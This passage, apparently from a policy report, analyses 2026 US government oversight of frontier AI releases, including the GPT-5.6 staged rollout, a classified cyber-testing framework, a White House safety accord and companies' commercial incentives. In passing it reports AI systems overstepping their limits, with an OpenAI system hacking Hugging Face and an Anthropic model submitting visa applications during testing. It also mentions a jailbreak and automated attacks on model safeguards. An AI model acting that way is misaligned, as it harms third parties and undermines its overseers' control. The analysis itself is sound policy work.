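OpenAI was already cooperating with officials when the request arrived. It had been showing them what GPT-5.6 could do for about a month, and Altman had discussed the model at the White House in early June. According to Axios' source, this work began before Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the export order cannot have prompted it. A company that has spent weeks preparing a launch with officials will find it awkward to refuse their request.

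However, OpenAI accepted more than its prior cooperation explains. It had already previewed GPT-5.6 to officials for about 30 days, the maximum in the executive order, although for part of that time they may have watched demonstrations rather than tested the model. The White House then asked for more, including a say over individual customers, which the company had not expected.

The short delay made it easier for OpenAI to agree. Altman expected a wait of a couple of weeks, and the preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI also faced less competition than usual at the start, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline until 1 July. After that, each day of delay gave customers more reason to choose Anthropic. OpenAI's objection to a permanent process suggests that it would have resisted a longer delay more strongly. Officials let the launch go ahead on roughly the schedule OpenAI wanted, so it never had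 to decide whether to do so.

OpenAI and the administration also agreed on part of the risk. A source quoted in CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) said both saw GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 chips running for a year, on automated attacks against its own safeguards. It also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

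But OpenAI did not think Sol had reached the most dangerous level in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI considered the model better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish. That assessment supports a cautious launch with strong safeguards, but it does not explain why officials, who knew less than OpenAI about its customers, should approve those customers one by one.

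Fear of an order best explains that concession, though the evidence is circumstantial. The Commerce Department had issued its order against Anthropic twelve days before Altman told his staff. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials on the calls with Amodei before that order. Cairncross's office then helped make the request to OpenAI. Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6. OpenAI therefore had reason to think of export controls even if nobody mentioned them.

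OpenAI's public explanation fits this reading. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which makes sense only if it expected that refusing would lead to a longer delay. Refusing could have led to a formal order, but also to slower testing or a smaller role in designing the new framework. Neither OpenAI nor the officials quoted in the press described a threat.

The April case helps test the fear explanation. Anthropic put off its expansion before the government had used export law against any AI model, so a developer may accept a delay without that precedent. But Anthropic already had reason to fear the government in April, because the Pentagon had blacklisted it. The comparison is also limited because OpenAI had a much better relationship with the administration than Anthropic did.

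The most plausible explanation combines these motives. OpenAI would probably have agreed to some staggering because it had cooperated before and had its own concerns about misuse. It accepted the customer list because the wait was short and refusing looked risky after what had happened to Anthropic. If officials had asked for six months, earlier cooperation and concerns about misuse would have been much weaker reasons to agree, and OpenAI's compliance would have depended more on its fear of an order.

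### Security or national preference?

The April objection put the US government's needs before everyone else's, including those of American companies. Both reported reasons applied to American as well as foreign users, so neither was about keeping Mythos from foreigners. If Anthropic really had too little computing power, a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Tokyo would both have had to wait for the National Security Agency. The security objection applied to any new user, since an American company can leak its access too.

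Nationality mattered more once officials began making exceptions. Japan's finance minister met Bessent on the same day the banks did, and when Japan got access, its digital minister welcomed it as a step for "like-minded nations", according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Washington could now offer access to friendly governments. Giving allies' banks access could also serve American security, because a successful attack on a large Japanese bank could harm American ones.

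Axios sees the limits on allies' access as part of a "transactional approach to alliances", in which partners have to help the United States win the AI race. It counts the GPT-5.6 rollout among the administration's restrictions, but the rollout is weak evidence of national preference because it shut out nearly all Americans too. During the preview, the European Commission had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, another OpenAI model.

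The administration did not consistently put Americans first in these months. On 12 May the Treasury secretary encouraged Japanese banks to expect access to Mythos, and on 12 June the commerce secretary barred all foreigners from its successor. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile", which fits this sequence.

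Still, officials who approve customers one at a time can favour Americans without giving a reason, which makes the preference easy to hide. The official who defended putting American testers before British ones in September, by contrast, openly cited nationality. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 organisations in the preview. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many were foreign or whether officials turned any foreign customers away.

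## The 2026 testing framework and the White House accord

OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for releasing the models that followed GPT-5.6. President Trump had already ordered agencies to design one, based on voluntary testing, in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. In September he and six company leaders added a one-page accord on safety controls. No law requires developers to take part in either, yet by October critics were calling the testing system a form of licensing.

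### How the June order works

The order gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. Its text in the Federal Register describes a process with five steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models perform advanced cyber tasks.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
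3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early.

The definition depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

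Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot tell on its own whether the system applies to its model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* says developers of models with significant cyber capabilities should expect to have to ask. Even a company that does not want to take part may therefore have to contact the government to find out whether its model is covered. The secrecy serves a purpose, because publishing the tests would show foreign intelligence services which abilities worry the NSA and would let developers tune models to score just below the threshold.

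The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. Officials previewed GPT-5.6 for about 30 days, and selected customers then had exclusive access for another 13. On a similar schedule, ordinary customers would wait about six weeks. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14.

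Ropes & Gray considers the NSA's lead role significant because it has an intelligence agency evaluating commercial products. The NSA was also using Anthropic's Mythos by April, so it may want the models it designates for its own work. The order mandates safeguards against leaks and theft, and "use" requirements for the government's access. It does not specify whether agencies may only test a model during the 30 days or also use it in their work.

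The order somewhat favors Americans but does not exclude anyone. It directs CISA to help American agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But it does not define "trusted partners" or require them to be American. Its only guidance is that their early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under that wording, a Canadian power company could qualify, especially if its grid supplies American homes.

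### The clause against licensing

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that, before the May draft, some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company may sell it. The draft and the signed order both reject that model. The signed order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them.

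This clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can read into that one section. A later section preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export law when he cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the signing, so he did not contradict the order.

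Developers also can't enforce the clause in court because the order, like most executive orders, says that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A company that felt it had to wait for permission could quote the clause to officials or reporters, but it could sue only under some other law.

BGR also notes that the signed version added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. They consult the secretary through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's model testers at CAISI. This makes sense for testing, but it also means that a developer discussing a voluntary review is dealing partly with the department that can issue an export order the same day.

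### The framework due in August

The order left most of the working rules to a framework that the agencies had 60 days to design. The Congressional Research Service gave 1 August as the deadline for defining a covered frontier model. The administration had not published the framework as of October.

Protecting the hacking tests does not explain all of this secrecy. Officials could have kept the tests and the threshold classified and still published how a developer joins, who can become a trusted partner, how long partners have access to a model before the public does, and what a company can do if officials object to a customer. They may have preferred to vary the terms between companies, which is easier when nobody can compare them.

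For foreign customers, the most important of these terms is whether American organisations go first. The order does not settle this. In September, officials wanted American testers to go before British ones, which suggests a preference for American organisations. But because the framework's text has not been published, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials were applying it or asking for something extra. A British official who objected would not know whether to request a change to the rules or an exception to them.

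Smaller developers also have reason to complain about unpublished rules. Five large companies already have testing agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI could send technical experts to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6. A start-up without such an agreement or experts to send would learn the terms only by asking, perhaps just before a launch. Few start-ups will build a model that crosses the threshold, but many sell products that run on other companies' models. If a larger rival becomes a trusted partner, it can build with a new model weeks before these start-ups can. Ropes & Gray lists competition among the issues a company should examine before it joins.

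### The September accord

By September, the immediate worry had shifted from people who might misuse models to the models themselves. An OpenAI system had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and several developers were calling for the industry to slow down. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says safety concerns had reached a boiling point.

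On 29 September Trump met technology executives for lunch at the White House and signed an accord with six of them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. The accord is called both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general.

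Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

- controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that stop it from hacking other systems;
- monitoring of those controls inside the company, by staff with enough authority to act;
- an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work;
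- a committee of the company's board, which reviews the reports from the internal and external auditors.

The accord set no penalties and no dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside him, more modestly described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord's text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but neither man seemed in a hurry to do that. Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth, and Johnson said that agreement in Congress was "elusive".

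Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that the idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped win over the other guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

Zuckerberg took part in the accord after the White House had publicly called on Meta in June to submit its models for government review. Under the accord, a company answers to an auditor it has hired and to its own board, and none of the four steps gives the government access to a model. Meta may have found this easier to accept than testing by CAISI, though its support for the accord does not show that it opposed CAISI testing.

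Signing also required little new action. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. The accord contains no request to delay a model, turn away a foreign customer or serve an American one first, so it is poor evidence of how the companies would respond to such a request.

### Who carries out the accord

Five days after the lunch, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and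 infrastructure providers as well as AI companies.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force had not yet formally met, but its leaders responded with a message to all the companies, saying that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated".

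On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of the models themselves (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). If the government acts on the biosecurity part, it could become interested in models that the June order's definition leaves out. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

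The people who run the task force have dealt with these companies before, sometimes harshly. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton will run the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office was involved in the requests about GPT-5.6 and the British testers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary whose memo justified labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

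Developers have reason to be wary of that reporting system, because Amazon's report of a jailbreak led to the June order against Fable 5 within a day. A company that finds a similar flaw in its own model may wonder whether reporting it promptly will lead to help or a shutdown. Officials could reduce this worry by promising not to restrict a model while its developer fixes a flaw it has reported, though they might not want to commit to this before knowing how serious the flaw is.

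The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, after the task force met with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

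These dates make the accord easier to check than the promises of 2023, which nobody was assigned to check. Outsiders can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor is any good. Each company is to hire its own auditor, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the problem is real. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but American law sets standards for audits of public companies and has a separate body inspect the firms that perform them, while the accord provides for neither.

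Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton could allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for American stockbrokers. That body can fine and expel brokers because federal law requires most of them to belong. Without a similar law, an AI organisation could set standards but would struggle to punish a company that was willing to leave.

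### Is this licensing in all but name?

Critics of the testing system think companies now need the government's permission to release their most capable models, whatever the June order says. Conner calls this "de facto licensing", and Constantin and Rostoum have described the government's role in similar terms. Ropes & Gray says more cautiously that the order's arrangements, including the review periods and the trusted-partner tier, "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

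The administration replies, as it did over GPT-5.6, that a developer can release a model whenever it likes. This is legally correct. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, unlike a drug company that sells an unapproved drug.

The two sides disagree partly because critics are describing how officials behave, while the administration is describing what the order requires. Comparing the system with an ordinary licence shows how far each is right.

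| What a licensing system usually has | What the June order provides | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to apply before release | No duty | Anthropic and OpenAI let officials examine Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 first |
| A published standard | A classified threshold | Officials gave conflicting reasons for keeping Fable 5 offline |
| A deadline for the decision | Up to 30 days before partners get access, and no limit after that | OpenAI's preview for selected customers lasted 13 days |
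| A penalty for release without approval | None | The Commerce Department shut foreigners out of Fable 5 three days after a launch that officials had not stopped |
| A way to appeal | None | A White House official denied that anyone had given OpenAI permission |

In practice, two developers had to take officials' wishes about a release almost as seriously as a licensing decision, but they got few of the protections that normally come with one. A licence applicant can read the standard, knows when to expect an answer and can challenge a refusal. A licence also gives its holder some security, whereas Anthropic lost Fable 5 even though it had put the model through government testing. In these respects, the voluntary system can be worse for a developer than a formal one.

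The critics' evidence still comes from only a few months and two companies, and both the Fable 5 order and the GPT-5.6 preview came before the framework was due. Officials could argue that those were improvised responses to an emergency, which the framework is meant to replace. The September request about British testers is evidence that officials kept improvising, but it delayed access for one foreign agency, not a general release.

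The licensing argument is weaker still against the accord, which involves no review before release. The accord's critics mostly complain that it requires too little. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he doubted that relying on self-policing was wise. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, though with questions still open. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually objects to government control of business, so this approval suggests that the accord does not work like a licence.

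### What a company would lose by declining

A developer that stayed out of the testing framework would lose the chance to learn whether its model counts as covered and to help choose the trusted partners. It might also attract public criticism, as Meta did in June.

The larger risk is that officials would restrict the model by other means. The best evidence is the order Anthropic received in June, hours after it left Fable 5 and Mythos 5 online against officials' wishes. Anthropic had refused an emergency request about models already on sale, so the case does not show that officials would punish a company merely for skipping a test. But a developer that skipped the test would have no sympathetic testers inside the government if another company later reported a flaw, although Anthropic had such testers at CAISI and still received the order.

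Declining the accord looks much safer, and a company that makes no promises under it avoids one legal risk. If a signatory falsely said it had hired an independent auditor by 31 December, the Federal Trade Commission could check that specific statement and pursue it as deceptive.

The Justice Department may have reduced that advantage. On 3 December, the same day as the accord's deadlines, it issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026), officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, which overlap with the accord's steps. Prosecutors normally consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek. A company with good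 controls should lose nothing by refusing to sign, but one that had neither signed nor built the controls could be in more trouble if its model broke into someone's computers. The guidance covers signatories and non-signatories alike, so it gives companies a reason to adopt the accord's controls but little reason to sign.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have refused to join the testing framework. The closest thing to a refusal was that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch on 29 September. Both companies build their own AI models, and the accord was not restricted to leading model developers, since Nvidia, which is mainly a chip designer, signed it. Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so general hostility to oversight is unlikely to explain why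 it did not sign.

Neither company is known to have suffered for staying out of the accord. That supports the administration's claim that it is voluntary, but is weak evidence about the testing framework, where officials have more reason to care whether a developer takes part. A better test would be a developer releasing a highly capable hacking model without showing it to the government first. If officials did nothing, the critics would have to withdraw much of their argument. Developers have had little reason to try this, since early review takes a few weeks and a binding order could lose them every foreign customer.

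## What companies gain and lose by putting the United States first

About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site that reported on the company's filing for its initial public offering. That much foreign business gives Anthropic good reason to resist a government request to put US interests first. But the company has also turned away some foreign customers on its own initiative, and its chief executive wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

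### Turning away Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic has long refused to serve customers in certain countries, including China. Some Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force Chinese-controlled companies to share data and help intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

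TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions, and that no major American AI company had publicly made such a move before. Anthropic was therefore willing to lose money over a national security concern, though the ban also gave it some protection from rivals who wanted to copy its models.

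The ban is weak evidence that Anthropic would put Americans ahead of allies. It excludes customers because of who controls them, and a French bank can use Claude on the same terms as an American one. Anthropic also said it wanted its technology to serve "US and allied strategic interests". The ban also did not earn Anthropic lasting goodwill in Washington, since the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk six months later.

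### What developers want the government to control

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from the company's newest models. He compares frontier models to airliners, which need government certification before they can carry passengers. He proposes letting the government block or reverse a model's release because of unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that could speed up the other three. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's accompanying proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order.

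OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a week earlier. The plan would also make testing mandatory, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the testers could not stop a release.

| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Who tests | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises | CAISI, with a new industry of private assessors |
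| Can officials block a release? | Yes, for unacceptable risks in the four areas | No |
| Protection for the developer | Safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions | A deadline, after which the company may release the model anyway |

OpenAI's plan would have let officials test GPT-5.6 but not choose its first customers. Anthropic's would have let them block Fable 5 over its hacking abilities, but only in light of an outside assessment. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that the administration used "exactly that authority" against Anthropic days after Amodei's essay appeared, but this overlooks the conditions he attached. A company can support a power to block releases and still consistently object when officials use a different power without those safeguards.

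Neither plan is about serving Americans first. Amodei wants the United States to lead, but as part of a coalition of democracies that share chips freely with each other, deny them to adversaries and defend each other against hostile AI. In September, Anthropic appears to have granted a request to keep a model from British testers until American agencies had finished with it. That fits poorly with Amodei's aim, so the company's stated principles are an imperfect guide to its conduct.

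OpenAI faces a similar tension. In its March 2025 proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan, it urged Washington to export "democratic AI", by which it meant getting friendly countries to adopt American systems. OpenAI can support American leadership and still object to requests that make its product less dependable for those countries. It did so in June 2026, when it complained that the staggered launch of GPT-5.6 kept the model from "global partners".

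The positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are easier to judge from what they have signed. Each takes part in CAISI's testing, the September accord or both, but in doing so none accepted a government veto over releases or promised to favour Americans.

In July, Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight (downloadable) models, a field that Chinese developers lead. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline to sign, although Amodei wrote that the company had never called for banning open models. The restriction might have hurt the signatories' Chinese rivals, so these companies do not automatically support policies that favour American companies.

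### What Washington can offer and withhold

Government contracts are a small part of companies' incentive to comply. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The Pentagon agreement it lost was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of that revenue.

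Anthropic depends much more on other government contractors. Eastmoney reports that about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company also owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. All three sell to the government. If officials made them choose between federal work and Anthropic, the company could lose a sales channel and the servers that run its models.

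Developers also want favours from the government. Anthropic has lobbied for strict controls on chip exports and faster approval of energy projects, and new data centres need many chips and a lot of electricity. A company can have these interests in mind when the government makes a request, even if no official mentions them.

Export enforcement also gives officials leverage over Anthropic. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the company's disclosure that its export compliance measures have not always worked and that it has voluntarily reported violations. The Commerce Department has wide discretion over how harshly to treat such violations, so a company that has reported some has a particular reason to stay on good terms with the department.

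Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that restrictions like those of June could recur, last longer or cover more models. It also said that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions in February, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in a prospectus because investors can sue over one that they leave out, so these warnings are not forecasts. The warnings do confirm, however, that Anthropic's lawyers take the possibility of another order seriously.

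### What foreign customers are worth

If a third of Anthropic's revenue still came from abroad in the third quarter of 2026, foreign customers paid it about $5.7 billion in three months, more than 200 times the quarterly value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic has kept investing abroad. According to Oninvest, the company opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, while the export order was in force, and its head of international operations told reporters there that the restrictions might end within days.

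These figures suggest that a developer should turn down government contracts offered in return for excluding foreigners. The decision changes if refusing might lead to an order that shuts the model down for everyone, as happened in June.

Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month, a third of it from foreign customers. A two-week delay for those customers would cost about $16 million, while an 18-day shutdown for all customers would cost $60 million. If the company considers only these losses, it should comply when it thinks refusing has more than about a one-in-four chance of causing the shutdown. A three-month delay for foreign customers would cost $100 million, so refusing would be cheaper even if it were certain to cause the 18-day shutdown.

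The example leaves out effects that could be larger than the immediate losses. Officials might impose a longer ban the second time, which is a reason to comply. Foreign customers might stop trusting a supplier that makes them wait, which is a reason to refuse. Some customers will still buy after a two-week wait, so a short delay may cost the company less than the example assumes.

The June shutdown may have cost Anthropic little at first. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that developers typically subsidise their most powerful models at launch, and that Anthropic was offering Fable 5 to paying subscribers for two weeks before adding usage fees. The company also has money to withstand a dispute, with reserves that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts at $131 billion. But Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing power, and it made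 an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It could survive a few bad weeks, but it made those commitments on the assumption that it would keep selling worldwide.

### Employees and investors

A request to exclude foreigners can bar some of a developer's own staff from its models, though fewer than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest. They put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading developers at up to 70%, and argue that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers out of their own models. But many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign persons. Even a small group can be hard to replace, however, if it includes the people who know how to fix a model's safeguards.

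Refusing the government can help a company recruit. Semafor reports that most of Anthropic's conflicts with Washington, including the one over autonomous weapons, improved its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire. But employees do not object to all government involvement. In July more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers asked the government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, and Anthropic joined them. Neither that petition nor the brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in the Pentagon case was about which country's customers get a model first. An executive who withholds a model from foreigners for a few weeks on safety grounds would probably face less protest from employees than one who drops limits on surveillance.

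Investors' reactions are also hard to predict. Axios suggested in June that customers who feared new restrictions would spread their spending across several suppliers, which could limit Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth. DW expected the dispute to worry investors, but Jay Ritter, an IPO expert it quoted, thought it would not deter them because the market expected the restrictions to end soon. The restrictions did end, and Anthropic's share sale in November was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press. The sale shows that investors could accept the risk of another short interruption, but they have not had to value a frontier developer that has permanently lost its foreign customers.

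### What directors may give up for the country

Corporate law rarely forces directors to refuse a domestic-first request. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, whose courts generally do not second-guess directors who act in good faith, inform themselves and have no personal stake in the outcome. Even the directors of an ordinary company, who must work for its stockholders, could defend a short delay as a way to avoid a costly order. Delaware's corporation statute also lets companies transact any lawful business that the board finds "to be in aid of governmental authority", though directors who use this power still owe the stockholders loyalty.

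Directors would have a weaker legal position if they admitted that stockholders could expect nothing in return. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified advertising site. The directors had wanted to preserve the site's public-service culture, but the court held that a for-profit company could not use such a defence for a purpose unconnected to stockholder value. A board that cited patriotism as its only reason for abandoning foreign customers could face the same objection, so competent lawyers would advise it to cite the risk of a government order as well.

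Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more freedom. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's for-profit company took the same legal form in October 2025.

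The stated purpose refers to humanity, not the United States. A director could still argue that humanity is safer if democracies lead in AI, and that helping the American government serves that end. Another could argue that a hospital in Denmark needs the model to defend its networks as much as one in Ohio does. Delaware law would probably protect a decision based on either argument, since it requires only that directors be informed, have no conflict of interest and not decide irrationally. The Danish hospital could not sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, because only stockholders with a minimum holding can do that.

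Outside investors would also struggle to remove directors who gave up revenue. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors can sell their shares, but a small group of insiders will decide how much foreign business Anthropic is willing to lose.

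Directors have this freedom only when the government requests something rather than orders it. They may not knowingly make the company break the law, so they can challenge a valid order in court but must obey it in the meantime.

### How allies responded to the June shutdown

French politicians on both the far right and the far left condemned the June order. Christakis reports in *The Anthropic episode* that Jordan Bardella, on the right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, called France "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesperson said the order showed that Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

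Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the order was not aimed at Europe, since Americans lost access to the models too. He also warns that Europe is not better off without such models, because its banks and hospitals need them to find security flaws before attackers do. That need limits how far allies can retaliate against an American developer. An interviewee in Fortune (2026) expected some foreign customers to switch to domestic models but thought Europe had no real alternative of its own.

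Foreign governments kept cooperating with Washington while they complained. In late June, with the order still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. By 1 July, just after the order ended, an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a dialogue on technology, including frontier models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design controls so that the controls are not "something that gets imposed". An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, said governments would work with American systems where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to those systems, so it benefits if governments think this way.

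Rival developers quickly used the order in their marketing. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the marketing, but developers cannot train a competitive model in a day or two, so they must have been working on the models well before the order.

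Governments that want "sovereign AI", meaning systems that no other country can switch off, often start from Chinese models. Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Both governments still rely on Alibaba for later versions of Qwen, but it cannot withdraw a model they have already downloaded. K2-Think came out in 2025, so the June order did not start this trend.

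There is little evidence that many customers have left American developers because of the shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many AI models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, and price probably explains much of the growth. OpenRouter also attracts customers who can switch easily, so its figures may not reflect how banks or governments behave.

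Anthropic's sales suggest that customers did not leave en masse. Sales were $17.0 billion in the third quarter, compared with $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz notes that quarterly growth slowed to about 45%, but mainly blames stronger competition, unpopular models and Fable's data retention rules. American gains could have offset some foreign losses in these totals. Large organisations also take months to change suppliers, so any shift that began in June might not yet show in the figures.

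### When European law requires the opposite

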